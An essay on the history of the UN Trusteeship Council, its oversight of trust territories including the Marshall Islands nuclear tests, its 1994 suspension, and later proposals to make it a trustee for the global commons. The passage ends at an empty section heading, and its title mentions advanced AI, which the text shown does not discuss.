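# The UN Trusteeship Council after 1994: proposals to make it a trustee for the global commons, and whether such a body could hold advanced AI for humanity

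## What the Trusteeship Council did and why it stopped work in 1994

The Trusteeship Council is one of the six principal organs of the United Nations, established by the UN Charter like the General Assembly and the Security Council. It supervised the states that governed eleven "trust territories", ten of them former German possessions and one Italian, until their inhabitants governed themselves. The last was the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands, whose last remaining part, Palau, became independent on 1 October 1994. The Council suspended its operations a month later. It still exists but has had no new task since.

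Some governments want to close the Trusteeship Council. Others, and two Secretaries-General, have proposed making it a trustee for the global commons. A more recent question is whether a similar body could supervise or hold advanced artificial intelligence on humanity's behalf. The global commons are the areas outside any state's jurisdiction, usually listed as the high seas, the atmosphere, outer space and Antarctica, although every state has sovereignty over the air above its own land and seven states claim parts of Antarctica. The common heritage of mankind is a narrower legal principle. Where it applies, no state may own the area or its resources, and some institution must manage them for the benefit of all. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it applies to the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction and the minerals there, but not to the water above, where ships of any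 state may sail and fish.

### From mandates to trust territories

The trusteeship system succeeded the mandates of the League of Nations, the UN's forerunner. After the First World War, the victors governed Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces as mandates rather than formally annexing them, and sent yearly reports to a League commission in Geneva. Under Article 22 of the League's Covenant, the well-being and development of the peoples concerned formed "a sacred trust of civilisation". The language was paternalistic, since it rested on the claim that these peoples could not yet stand by themselves. But it contained a legal idea that outlived the League: a state can hold power over a territory without owning it, and must then use that power for someone else's good.

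The founders of the UN kept the idea in 1945 but wrote new rules for it. Chapter XII of the Charter sets up an International Trusteeship System, and Chapter XIII creates the Council to oversee it. The United Nations' *International Trusteeship System* lists three kinds of territory that could enter: League mandates, territories taken from enemy states in the Second World War, and colonies whose rulers chose to put them there. Ten of the eleven trust territories had been mandates, and the other, Italian Somaliland, was taken from a defeated enemy. No state volunteered a colony, and South Africa, which held the mandate over South West Africa (now Namibia), refused to place it under trusteeship. The system covered a small part of the population of dependent territories, which was 750 million in 1945, nearly a third of humanity, according to the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library (2020).

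Article 76 of the Charter sets out four aims for the trusteeship system. The first is to further international peace and security. The second is to promote the political, economic, social and educational advancement of the inhabitants and their "progressive development towards self-government or independence", according to each territory's circumstances and the freely expressed wishes of its people. The other two are to encourage respect for human rights and to ensure equal commercial treatment for all UN members. Independence was now an explicit possibility for every territory in the system, whereas the League's Covenant had offered that prospect only to the former Ottoman lands.

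### How the supervision worked

A territory entered the trusteeship system only when the state controlling it agreed written terms with the UN. Each territory had its own agreement, which named an administering authority to make the laws, run the courts and schools, and take charge of defence. Article 81 allowed the UN itself to be the administering authority, but in all eleven cases one or more states filled the role.

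The Council, which held its first session in March 1947, examined how trust territories were governed but did not govern them itself. It relied mainly on annual reports from the administering authority, petitions from the inhabitants, and missions it sent to the territories. The United Nations' *Repertory of Practice of United Nations Organs*, a running record of how UN bodies have applied each article of the Charter, describes the routine in the last years of the system, when only the Pacific Islands remained, under US administration. American representatives opened the discussion of the annual report with a statement. The president or vice-president of Palau added to it, formally as a special representative of the administering authority, though Palauan speakers still criticised Washington. Council members responded, the Americans made closing remarks, and a small drafting committee turned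 the discussion into conclusions and recommendations. The Council voted on these or accepted them without a vote, then sent them to the Security Council.

Petitions were the only channel to the Council that did not pass through the administering authority, the state governing the territory. Between 1989 and 1994 the Council examined 212 written petitions and 34 other communications, and heard 35 petitioners in person, on subjects from living conditions to claims for war damage. Its response was modest. It took note of the petitions and drew petitioners' attention to the observations that its members and the administering authority had made during the session. A Palauan who complained about the United States might therefore be referred to the United States' own statements.

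Visiting missions could observe a vote or report on conditions. The Charter allowed for visits at times agreed with the administering authority, and the United States requested all four missions to Palau between 1989 and 1993. The Soviet Union opposed the 1989 mission, asking why the Council had to convene a special session so hastily to visit only one part of the territory. The United States replied that no periodic mission had gone since 1985 and that the new mission's report should be ready for the next regular session. The Council voted three to one to send the mission.

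The Council could question, publish and recommend, but it never owned or governed a trust territory. It had no power to administer, so it depended on the administering authority's willingness to listen. The UN press release *Trusteeship Council Elects President, Vice-President of Seventy-Fourth Session, Adopts Provisional Agenda* blurs this by describing the Council as "created to administer" the eleven territories.

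Palau's experience gives some reason to question how much this was worth to the inhabitants. In 1989, according to the chapter on Article 76 in the UN's *Repertory*, Palau's special representative told the Council that the islands were far from the economic self-sufficiency the trusteeship agreement called for, and that it was unfair to put their future status to a vote before the United States had met its obligations. The United States replied that the islands did not have to reach any objective standard of development first. In October 1990 the US Department of the Interior ordered one of its officials to Palau, to report directly to Washington. Palau's representative called the order a usurpation of the powers of its constitutional government. The United States defended it as a way to restore the territory's fiscal credibility, and the British delegation agreed that it was necessary. The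 Council let the Palauans make these complaints in public, on the record and in front of the United States, but it did not rule on them.

### Strategic areas and the nuclear tests

American forces had taken the Pacific Islands from Japan with heavy losses, and after the war the US military wanted them for bases. Some of its leaders wanted to annex them outright. The Charter accommodated these interests by letting a trusteeship agreement designate all or part of a territory as a "strategic area". Under Article 83, the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, exercised the UN's functions in strategic areas, including approving the agreement and any change to it. For ordinary trust territories, those functions belonged to the General Assembly, where the United States had one vote among many. Washington could therefore accept international supervision of the islands without the risk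 that a majority of other states would rewrite the terms.

Only the Pacific Islands were ever designated a strategic area, in the agreement of 1947. The Trusteeship Council still did the everyday work on political, economic, social and educational matters there, but as the Security Council's assistant and "without prejudice to security considerations". The agreement also let the United States close areas for security reasons and decide for itself how far reports, petitions and visits would apply inside them.

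The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, in the east of the territory. It carried out 67 tests between 1946 and 1958, with a combined force more than 7,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to UN human rights office figures cited in the Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). The first two tests came a year before the trusteeship agreement, and the rest took place under it.

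The Marshallese petitioned the Council in 1954 for an immediate end to experiments with lethal weapons in their islands, and some of their leaders travelled to New York that year and again in 1956. The Council heard the petition, but the nuclear tests continued until 1958, as the UN Human Rights Council (2022) recalled in a resolution. The government of the Marshall Islands points out that they took place under two of the Trusteeship Council's own resolutions, 1082 and 1493. Hilda Heine (2025), the country's president, told the General Assembly that those resolutions are the only time a UN organ has so explicitly allowed nuclear detonations. She called the Council an early and important platform for Marshallese voices but said it "fell short of its mandate".

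It is hard to disagree with her. The Council's purpose was the welfare of the inhabitants, and they made a direct request to it on a matter of life and health, but the government it was supervising carried on. The Council had reports, petitions and visits to work with. The United States put its security first, which the Charter left it room to do, and the Council did not stand in its way.

### Who sat on the Council

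Article 86 gave a seat to every state that administered a trust territory and to each permanent member of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) that did not. The General Assembly elected enough other members, for three-year terms, so that half the Council administered trust territories and half did not.

The number of elected seats therefore equalled the number of administering states minus the number of permanent members that administered no territory. When the Council first met in 1947, Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were administering territories, while China, the Soviet Union and the United States were not. That left two elected seats, which went to Iraq and Mexico. Later that year the United States took on the Pacific Islands, making six administering states and two permanent members without territories.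 The General Assembly then had to fill four elected seats, and the Council grew from ten members to twelve.

Each member had one vote, and a simple majority decided. There was no veto, so the Soviet Union could lose by three to one or four to one over Palau. The balance of membership was a compromise between states with colonial interests and states without them. The inhabitants of the territories had no seats and appeared as petitioners or in the delegation of the state that governed them.

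Article 86 was meant to divide the Council equally between members that administered trust territories and members that did not. As territories became independent, the states that had administered them lost their seats unless they were permanent members of the Security Council, and the elected seats disappeared too. By the end, the United States was the only administering member. The other four permanent members already outnumbered it, so there was nobody to elect. Since Palau became independent, no member has administered a territory, and only the five permanent members remain. An election cannot restore the balance, because any new member would also be non-administering.

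### How the work ended

By the late 1980s the Pacific Islands territory had split into four political entities, which left trusteeship at different times. In December 1990 the Security Council ended the agreement for the Federated States of Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and the Northern Mariana Islands. The Northern Marianas, with Palau's support, had asked to be left out of that decision. They are a commonwealth in political union with the United States, not an independent state, which does not quite match the UN's usual summary that all eleven territories became independent or joined independent neighbours.

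Palau took longer because of its constitution. The United States had offered it a Compact of Free Association, under which Palau would be a sovereign state while the United States kept responsibility for its defence and paid it aid. But the Compact would have let nuclear-powered American vessels into Palauan waters, and because Palau's constitution had anti-nuclear provisions, approval needed 75 per cent of the vote. The Compact won majorities but never 75 per cent. Palau's negotiators proposed separating out the nuclear clause, and the United States replied that it was integral to the deal. In November 1992 Palauans voted, by 61.8 per cent, to lower the requirement to a simple majority. Opponents challenged the change in court in Palau and Honolulu, and Palau's courts upheld it.

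A mission from the Council observed the deciding plebiscite on 9 November 1993. The Compact won 68 per cent of the vote, a result that would have meant another failure under the old rule.

The Council took up the result at its session of 24 and 25 May 1994 and adopted two resolutions without a vote, as *Palau Compact implementation urged* reported. In the first, resolution 2199, it found that the people of Palau had freely exercised their right to self-determination and that the United States had "satisfactorily discharged its obligations", and it asked the two governments to bring the Compact into force on or about 1 October. In the second, resolution 2200, it amended its rules of procedure to drop the duty to meet every year. (The *Repertory* dates this resolution to 24 May; other UN accounts give 25 May.) From then on it would meet as occasion required, by its own decision or its president's,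 or at the request of a majority of its members, the General Assembly or the Security Council. The General Assembly's right to call a meeting lets the wider UN membership convene the permanent five in this one setting, though not tell them what to decide.

The Compact came into force on 1 October, and Palau became independent. On 1 November the Council met once more and suspended its operations. The Security Council did not formally end the trusteeship agreement for Palau until 10 November, when it unanimously passed resolution 956, sponsored by all five permanent members.

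Most of the speeches that day, in the UN Security Council's *3455th Meeting* (1994), were congratulatory. Jean-Bernard Mérimée of France, whose country then held the presidency of the Trusteeship Council, used his to respond to Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali's recommendation that year that the UN abolish the Trusteeship Council. Mérimée said the new rules made the cost of keeping it "negligible" and left future options open. He urged governments to think carefully before amending the Charter to abolish a body they could still turn to if they needed it, but did not say what they might need it for.

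### What is left of it

The Council has no territories, no reports to examine and no regular programme, but it still elects officers. The United Nations' *Trusteeship Council*, a list of the press office's notices, shows French and British diplomats exchanging the posts of president and vice-president from one session to the next. Recent meetings have been about two years apart. At the latest election, held on 12 December 2025 at the Council's 75th session and 1,720th meeting, Jay Dharmadhikari of France became president and James Kariuki of the United Kingdom, the outgoing president, became vice-president. Both were elected by acclamation because there were no other candidates. The transcript, which the UN's website files under the Council's Spanish name as the United Nations' *Consejo de Administración Fiduciaria* (2025), is a few hundred words long.

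Under "other matters", Kariuki raised the one item that was not routine, a letter that had arrived the previous afternoon from the Marshall Islands' ambassador, and proposed that the presidency consult the Marshallese delegation about the letter's request. No other member spoke. Three months earlier, Heine had reminded the General Assembly that the Council was due to meet in December, and had asked the UN to acknowledge and apologize for what took place "in its name and under its flag".

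President Heine was still asking for a UN apology for nuclear testing in September 2026, according to *President Heine warns against seabed mining, calls for UN nuclear testing apology* (2026) from the Pacific Islands News Association (PINA). On 1 October the UN human rights office recommended that the international community consider steps, through the Trusteeship Council, to acknowledge and apologise for the tests' effect on human rights. Six days later the Human Rights Council adopted by consensus a resolution on technical help for the Marshall Islands. Introducing it, Samoa's ambassador said that the Marshallese "did not ask to be placed under the UN trusteeship", as PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026) reported. The only business that a government is now pressing on the Trusteeship Council therefore concerns the Council's own conduct in the 1950s. When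 the Trusteeship Council adjourned in December 2025, it set no date for its next meeting and promised only thirty days' notice.

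## The case for making the Council trustee of the global commons

Malta had already proposed a new role for the Trusteeship Council when France urged governments in November 1994 to keep it in reserve. Guido de Marco, Malta's foreign minister, had presided over the General Assembly's 45th session, which opened in September 1990. In his closing address a year later, he said the Council had less to do because it had succeeded in bringing peoples to nationhood. He suggested that, in addition to its role under the Charter, it should "hold in trust for humanity humanity's common heritage and its common concerns".

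Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed in 1967 that the seabed be treated as common heritage. A common concern, by contrast, is a problem, such as climate change or the loss of species, in which every state has a legitimate interest even when the cause lies inside another state's borders. A trustee can hold the seabed, at least in law, but it can only watch over a common concern, because the forests or coalfields involved stay under national control. De Marco's successors never quite settled which of these roles they wanted the Council to have.

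The idea of making the Council a trustee for the global commons predates De Marco. According to *Vergemeinschaftung von Umweltgütern als Teil einer UN-Reform?*, a 2004 lecture by the environmental lawyer Peter Sand, Maurice Strong had formulated it by 1988. Strong was the Canadian who ran the UN's environment conferences at Stockholm in 1972 and Rio de Janeiro in 1992. His version reached the UN later, through an independent commission and then the Secretary-General's office, while Malta took its version directly to other governments and worked out the reasoning in much more detail.

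### Malta's reading of the Charter

Malta's ministers and diplomats discussed the idea with scholars, private organisations and other governments for four years. Malta then submitted an eight-page letter dated 2 June, the United Nations' *Request for the inclusion of an item in the provisional agenda* (1995). The UN General Assembly's *68th plenary meeting* (1995) records that the Assembly reached the item on 21 November, in a fifty-minute meeting that also filled seats on three UN bodies.

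Joseph Cassar, Malta's ambassador, made a practical case that day. He argued that states had written the notion of common heritage into several conventions, each covering its own area, and that their efforts were becoming scattered and needed a body to consider them as a whole. Cassar said that Malta's soundings had found broad support for a coordinating body, though he acknowledged that some of the governments in favour did not want the Council to take that role. This was Malta's own account of private conversations. He named three possible futures for the Council (a larger role, no change, or abolition) and asked the Assembly not to choose among them yet, but to have the Secretary-General collect governments' views in writing.

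Italy thought the proposal deserved "the most attentive consideration", and Nicaragua believed that the Council could matter again with suitable amendments and a renewed mandate. Afghanistan also backed Malta's proposal, but wanted the Council to study the danger of genocide as well. Its delegate complained that the Security Council discussed such events during or after a crisis, and under the threat of a veto. New Zealand had doubts about the whole idea. In December the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Review of the Role of the Trusteeship Council* (1995), that asked for written views.

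Malta stated its position most fully in its reply of 15 May 1996. The reply runs to thirty numbered paragraphs in the United Nations' *Examen du rôle du Conseil de tutelle* (1996), the French edition of the Secretary-General's compilation, while many governments' replies are only a few lines long.

The argument begins with the design of the Charter. Malta held that the founders entrusted each of the six principal organs with principles essential to international order, and that stability results from the balance among them. On this view, the end of the Council's original work does not justify abolishing it, because doing so would upset that balance.

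Malta argued that the Council's principle is trust, together with the shared responsibility it entails. Cassar had traced the term to English common law. Governments applied the principle to certain territories in 1945, but Malta held that it was not limited to them and so still applied after the last one became independent. Malta found some support for this in the Council's decision in May 1994 to change its rules so that it could meet whenever the need arose. In Malta's view, the Council had thereby acknowledged that its mandate had not ended.

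Malta next based its case on peace and security, which the Charter lists first among the trusteeship system's aims. Common responsibility for the trust territories prevented disputes between rival states that might have claimed them, and Malta called this a prototype of preventive diplomacy. The same reasoning applies to the seabed or an orbit. States that would otherwise compete for a resource can remove a cause of conflict by making it a common responsibility. Malta also quoted the leaders of the Security Council's members, who had warned at a summit in January 1992 that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could threaten peace.

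Malta based its proposal on an analogy with the trusteeship system. An area that a treaty places under the general responsibility of the international community would be a new trust territory, and the body that the treaty creates to manage it would be the administrator, as New Zealand once was for Western Samoa. The Council would coordinate the administrators, because their activities depend on one another.

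Malta wanted the treaty bodies to carry on, with the Council looking for gaps and duplication among them. It expected this to save money and to reveal other areas that states ought to manage together. Seeding the sea with iron, to make plankton absorb more carbon dioxide, shows the need for this kind of review. It involves the climate, marine life and the rules about dumping at sea, which governments deal with under separate treaties with separate memberships.

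The International Seabed Authority, created by the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, manages the minerals of the deep seabed for the benefit of mankind, so its position is somewhat like that of a state administering a trust territory. But such a state had a duty to report to the Council, which was the most important part of the old system. The Seabed Authority answers to the parties to its own Convention, and no treaty obliges it to report to the Trusteeship Council. Malta did not explain what would create such a duty. Without one, the Council could coordinate only the bodies that chose to cooperate with it.

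I would put less weight still on Malta's step from a lasting principle to a lasting organ.

Between 1967 and 1996, states wrote the idea of common responsibility into a series of conventions. The Council had no part in any of them, so the principle evidently does not depend on it. The remaining case for the Council is Cassar's practical argument that somebody should look at the commons as a whole, and that the UN already has a principal organ with no other work.

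### The Commission on Global Governance

Strong belonged to the Commission on Global Governance, an independent group under Ingvar Carlsson of Sweden and Shridath Ramphal of Guyana, which published its report, *Our Global Neighborhood*, in 1995. The report argued that the UN's worst failings were the collective failings of its member states, and that governments could carry out much of the necessary reform without amending the Charter. The trusteeship proposal was one of the few for which the Commission wanted amendments.

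Kul Chandra Gautam, a former UNICEF official who admired the plan, described it in *Ensuring United Nations Trusteeship of the Global Commons* (2013). The Council would be trustee of the atmosphere, outer space, the oceans beyond national jurisdiction, and the related environmental systems that support human life. Its trusteeship would also cover each generation's responsibilities to those that follow. The Commission reasoned that all nations have a vital interest in these things, so a body acting for all nations should oversee their use, including the rights and duties of states that exploit them. It thought responsibilities on that scale called for a principal organ of the UN.

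The new Council would be the chief forum on the global environment and related matters, and it would administer environmental treaties on subjects such as climate change, biodiversity, outer space and the law of the sea. It would refer economic and security questions to the Economic and Social Council, the Security Council or the General Assembly. A limited number of states would be members, and the General Assembly would decide how many and by what criteria. That would have ended the arrangement in which only the Security Council's five permanent members have seats.

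The Commission proposed to include civil society through an existing clause. Article 86 of the Charter already requires each member of the Council to send one "specially qualified person" to represent it. The Commission wanted governments to be free to choose either an official or a qualified person from outside government. The change was modest, since governments would still make the choice, but it would have allowed scientists or campaigners to hold voting seats.

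The Commission asked for much more than Malta did, because its Council would administer the treaties itself rather than coordinate the bodies that run them. The original Council never had the power to administer any trust territory. Each treaty also has its own parties, which complicates the proposal. The United States, for example, had ratified neither the Law of the Sea Convention nor the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. The General Assembly would have had to decide whether a state could help administer a treaty it had declined to join, and whether states that had joined would accept decisions from a Council on which they had no seat.

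Strong endorsed the plan in *Post-Rio Sustainable Development and the Summit*, soon after the report came out. He reasoned that no state can exercise sovereignty over the global commons alone, so the nations of the world should exercise trusteeship over them together. He thought this "the ideal function" for the Council, which no longer had its original task and was already a principal organ of the UN. The Council would oversee outer space, the oceans and the treaties that protect the major ecosystems.

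### What Kofi Annan proposed

Kofi Annan became Secretary-General in January 1997 and appointed Strong to coordinate his reform of the UN. Strong is therefore the person most likely to have brought the idea into Annan's report of that July, *Renewing the United Nations*, although the report's wording is much milder than the Commission's.

Annan set out the proposal in paragraphs 84 and 85. He began by observing that the UN exists mainly to serve its member states but also expresses the hopes of people everywhere, and that its dealings with civil society were growing in every major field. He thought governments, companies and voluntary bodies already worked together most closely on the global commons. In paragraph 85 he noted that member states seemed to have decided to keep the Trusteeship Council. He therefore proposed turning it into a forum where governments would act together as trustees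 to protect the global environment and shared areas such as the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. The Council would also link the UN with civil society on these matters.

Malta had argued that a principle of the Charter required the Council. Annan argued only that the Council still existed, so governments might as well use it. His argument is less grand but harder to refute, because it doesn't depend on a theory of what the founders meant.

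Annan does not seem to have pressed the trusteeship proposal when he presented the report to the General Assembly on 16 July. *Kofi Annan Proposes Way of Ending UN Persistent State of Near-Bankruptcy* (1997), the UN press release on the meeting, mentions "a new concept of Trusteeship" once, in its outline of the report. Its summary of his speech covers management, money and development.

In March 1998, Annan gave the reason that the earlier report had lacked in a three-paragraph note, the United Nations' *A new concept of trusteeship* (1998). He wrote that governments had created various bodies and treaties for parts of the environment since the 1992 Rio conference, but had no "high-level deliberative forum" that could take a comprehensive and long-term view of global trends and offer the world policy guidance. A new high-level council could do this if it had a well-defined mandate and did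 not duplicate existing bodies. The note does not make fully clear whether Annan still meant the old Council under new terms or a new one. He left the details to a task force under the head of the UN Environment Programme, and expected the Assembly to review the proposal later.

In his version, the member states are the trustees and the Council is where they meet to act as such, so the word "trustee" does not strictly apply to the Council itself. The Council would have had no title to the oceans, the atmosphere or anything else, and no power to bind a government or a treaty body. He did not offer a budget or a formula for membership.

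| | Malta, 1991–96 | Commission on Global Governance, 1995 | Annan, 1997–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Common heritage and common concerns | Atmosphere, outer space, oceans beyond national jurisdiction, life-support systems | Global environment and common areas such as oceans, atmosphere and outer space |
| The Council's work | Coordinate the treaty bodies | Administer environmental treaties and act as chief forum | Deliberate, take a long view, give policy guidance |
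| Who is the trustee | The UN, through the Council | The Council, for all nations | The member states together |
| Members | No new formula | Number and criteria left to the General Assembly | Not specified |
| Civil society | No stated role | Governments may nominate outsiders as their representatives | A link with the UN, in no stated form |
| Charter amendment | None put forward | Chapters XII and XIII | Not discussed |

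Annan's version asked the least of governments, which is some argument for it. Like the old Council, his forum could not have given orders. But the old Council could question a particular government about its annual report, while a forum on global trends would have had nobody in particular to question. Its member governments would have been discussing their own conduct as trustees, with no petitioners to interrupt them unless the link with civil society allowed for something similar.

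### States as trustees

Governments did not take up the proposal, but lawyers kept developing it. Their main contribution has been working out who the trustee is and what a trustee owes.

Sand drew on the public trust doctrine, which courts in several countries have used to limit what a government may do with natural resources. In 1892 the US Supreme Court held that Illinois could not give away the bed of Lake Michigan along the Chicago waterfront, because the state held it for the public. India's Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in 1996, when it cancelled a lease of riverside forest land to a motel company. Both courts treated the government's control of the resource as a duty to the public.

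Sand (2004), in *Sovereignty Bounded*, applied the same idea to states' rights under international law, which have been growing. The Law of the Sea Convention, for instance, gave coastal states the resources of the sea out to 200 nautical miles, much of which had been open to all. Sand argued that such rights are fiduciary, like a trustee's, and not proprietary, like an owner's, because the treaties that extend them also qualify them with obligations to the common interest. Trusteeship would then extend well beyond the areas that belong to nobody, to include a state's own fishing grounds.

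In his lecture of the same year, Sand described the international community as the creator of the trust, states as the trustees, and global civil society, including future generations, as the beneficiary. He used this scheme to correct a German government advisory council, which had proposed charging aviation and shipping for their use of international airspace and the high seas and had called the arrangement a form of trusteeship. The advisers pictured an institution that accounted to states for the money. Sand thought this was backwards, because in a public trust states must account to the public for the resource. Citizens would therefore need rights to information, to a hearing and to object, on the model of the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public participation in environmental decisions.

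Catherine Redgwell, who wrote the chapter on reforming the Trusteeship Council in a collection edited by Chambers and Green, addressed the fear that a trustee would take powers away from governments. *Governing the Global Commons* (Bosselmann, 2017) quotes her answer: "there is no transfer of sovereignty to the trust authority". The history of the trust territories supports her answer, because the Council supervised them for decades without acquiring sovereignty over any of them. But if states hand over no authority, a trustee that finds them in breach of their duties can do little except tell them so, as the Marshallese discovered.

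Bosselmann begins with political legitimacy. He argues that a state holds power only on behalf of its people, so it is already a kind of trustee. Because its people depend on an atmosphere and oceans that cross every border, its duty to them must extend to the global commons. He wants governments to act as environmental trustees at home and jointly for the global commons, and he thinks joint trusteeship will not happen without trusteeship at home. The law now treats the atmosphere as belonging to no one, so polluters use it for free. If everyone owned it in common, a trustee could charge for damage and reward those who protect it.

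Some of this argument is too hopeful. Bosselmann cites an estimate that about 90 companies account for two thirds of carbon emissions, and concludes that a global trusteeship institution "could quickly fix the problem of climate change". But those companies operate under the laws of particular states, several of which own some of the companies outright, so the institution would need those states to collect its charges. Elsewhere in the article he is more realistic, conceding that states "call the shots" and have mostly greeted proposals for UN trusteeship with hostility.

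He has since made the Earth itself the beneficiary. In the University of Auckland's *International law has failed the global environment* (2023), he called for an Earth Trusteeship Council and defined Earth trusteeship as government for the benefit of the Earth, with a basic duty to protect its ecological systems. He also said that international law placed no binding duty on states to protect the global environment, which is hard to reconcile with Sand's claim that states' rights are already fiduciary. The International Court of Justice has since moved the law somewhat closer to Sand's view, advising in July 2025 that states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate system. Other states can invoke that duty, but it still falls short of a trustee's duty to a beneficiary who can demand an account.

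Bharat Desai, an international lawyer at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, has made the proposal that stays closest to the existing Council. Desai (2021) proposes reviving it as guardian of common concerns, the common heritage and the global environment, for present and future generations, and presents this as continuing the League's "sacred trust". His earlier article, *On the Revival of the United Nations Trusteeship Council* (2016), argues that the Council could resume work within its existing structure by amending its rules and procedures. The Council did amend its rules in 1994, but only on when it meets. Whether it could take on a new subject in the same way depends on the Charter.

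SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons* argues from the Charter's wording. Article 85 concerns trusteeship agreements for "areas" not designated as strategic, and the essay reads the choice of "areas" over "territories" as leaving room for a new kind of subject. The argument is ingenious but weak, because Article 82 lets an agreement designate a strategic area within a trust territory, so the areas in Article 85 are most naturally the remaining parts of such territories. The essay is more useful on the division of labour. Annan had wanted a place to deliberate, but the essay complains that the UN already has plenty of those. It would leave declarations to the General Assembly and have the Council concentrate on action, using evidence from bodies such as the UN's climate science panel so that it need not hear every expert itself.

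Others have tried to widen the definition of a commons. Gautam reported, with evident sympathy, the case for including information technology, such as the internet, and some intellectual property, such as life-saving inventions. He also listed uses of the commons that might be charged for, including carbon emissions, seabed mining, satellite positions and the radio spectrum. The proceeds could repair damage, compensate the people harmed by it and reduce poverty. A Council with that income would be a trustee in a much fuller sense than Annan's forum, because it would have money to hold and distribute. It would also need the power to collect these payments, which no government has offered it.

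Hans van Willenswaard (2017), in *A Radical Middle Path to Global Transformation*, quoted Bosselmann's suggestion, from a dialogue at the UN, that an Earth Trusteeship Council would be a good place for states and civil society to discuss their responsibilities. In the most recent version of the idea, van Willenswaard (February 2026) proposed staging a "virtual" council without waiting for governments to create one. States, business and civil society would use it to experiment with reaching consensus, starting with subjects such as food as a commons.

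## The case for closing the Council, and the case for keeping it for territories

Boutros Boutros-Ghali, Annan's predecessor as Secretary-General, recommended in his annual report for 1994 that governments abolish the Council. He wrote the report while Palau was still a trust territory, and the United Nations reprinted it in its yearbook. He gave the Council four short paragraphs, covering its membership, its past work, the Palauans' vote, and its new rules, under which it would meet only when occasion required. "Nevertheless", he continued, the General Assembly should take steps to "eliminate the organ" under Article 108 of the Charter, which governs amendments.

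He gave no further reason. Presumably he thought the history was reason enough, since the last territory was about to leave and the Council would then have nothing to supervise. He had clearly considered letting the Council lie dormant, as it had just arranged to do at almost no cost, but he still wanted to close it.

Elsewhere in the report he described how easily the UN can close a body that the Charter does not protect. On 23 June 1994, after South Africa's first democratic government had taken office, the General Assembly used a single meeting to end the mandate of its Special Committee against Apartheid and drop apartheid from its agenda. The Assembly could end the committee by resolution because it had created it. Removing the Trusteeship Council requires an amendment to the Charter, which established it, and two thirds of the member states must ratify that amendment, including all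 five permanent members of the Security Council.

The UN was also short of money. Boutros-Ghali had told governments that, except in emergencies, it could no longer service meetings in the evenings, at night or at weekends. Closing the Council would have saved very little, but the shortage gave the UN some reason to review bodies that had no work.

### Nineteen replies

Governments gave the missing reasons two years later. In resolution 50/55 of December 1995, the UN General Assembly asked for their written views by 31 May 1996. It took no side, but noted the proposals from Malta and other governments and the report by Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali. He invited all 185 member states to write, and 19 had done so by 21 June.

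The United Nations published the replies in full. Eleven governments wanted to abolish the Council. Six supported giving it a role in the global commons or were at least open to the idea. Norway and Pakistan fitted neither group.

| Government | Date of reply (1996) | Position and main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **For abolition** | | |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 25 January | Saw no reason at present to keep it; an Assembly committee already covered the proposed new work |
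| Malaysia | 7 February | Mandate fulfilled |
| Ecuador | 28 February | Decolonisation was over, so the Council was unnecessary |
| Colombia | 15 March | Purpose achieved, and the UN was streamlining its organs |
| New Zealand | 21 May | Provisions obsolete; one amendment should remove them along with others |
| Belarus | 30 May | Historical role over; a new one would mean duplication and expense |
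| United Arab Emirates | 11 June | Task completed |
| United States | 11 June | Purpose achieved; leaving the Council in place was contrary to reform |
| Zimbabwe | 13 June | Mandate fulfilled |
| Jamaica | 20 June | All the trust territories had become independent |
| Iceland | 21 June | Original aims met; abolition should accompany a general strengthening of the UN |
| **For a commons role, or open to one** | | |
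| Malta | 15 May | Trust is a lasting principle of the Charter, and the treaty bodies need coordination |
| Nicaragua | 29 May | The Charter's provisions were out of date, but a reformed Council could safeguard the common heritage |
| Sweden | 29 May | A UN organ for the global commons could be vital, though it need not be a principal one |
| Italy | 30 May | Malta's proposal deserved consideration; abolition called for great caution |
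| Lesotho | 30 May | The common heritage needs a coordinated approach, and no institution was better suited |
| Slovenia | 30 May | Malta's proposal had merit; governments should study all the options |
| **Neither** | | |
| Pakistan | 31 May | Keep it as a principal organ and let the Assembly define its future work |
| Norway | 5 June | Mandate fulfilled, but a formal amendment to abolish it might not be advisable |

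The survey did produce a majority for abolition, but not a clear one, because the majority came entirely from replies that missed the deadline Boutros-Ghali had announced. The thirteen governments that replied on time split six to six, with Pakistan on neither side. Six more wrote in June, and all except Norway wanted abolition.

Only a tenth of the membership answered the survey, and governments chose whether to reply. The United States was the only permanent member of the Security Council to answer. Of the seven states that had administered trust territories, Italy, New Zealand and the United States replied, and they disagreed with one another. No state that had been a trust territory replied.

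The replies were also not independent of each other. All six sympathetic ones are dated between 15 and 30 May. Italy argued that trust and common responsibility were no less fundamental to the Charter than peace, security, equity, justice and the sovereign equality of states. Malta had listed the same five principles in the same order. This looks like the result of Maltese lobbying. On the other side, Jamaica ended its reply by repeating Boutros-Ghali's recommendation almost word for word.

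Malta's key term, "trust", may not have translated well. The French translators left it in English, in quotation marks. The United Nations' *Examen del papel del Consejo de Administración Fiduciaria* (1996) calls the principle *confianza mutua*, or mutual confidence, which describes a relationship between allies rather than a trustee's duty to a beneficiary. A Spanish-speaking diplomat could have read all thirty of Malta's paragraphs and missed the central legal idea.

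The group of six was also less firm than the group of eleven. Only Malta, Lesotho and Nicaragua said in writing that year that they wanted the Council to take on the role Malta had proposed. Italy and Slovenia wanted other governments to consider it. Sweden based its reply on the report of the Commission on Global Governance, whose co-chairman, Ingvar Carlsson, had been Sweden's prime minister until that March. But Sweden thought a subsidiary body might do the job as well as a principal organ, and said any change would need broad international support.

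The survey is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of opinion, but it does suggest that nine in ten governments did not think the fate of a principal organ of the UN was worth a page of writing. That indifference favoured leaving the Council dormant, because abolishing it required governments to act.

### Duplication, cost and colonial memory

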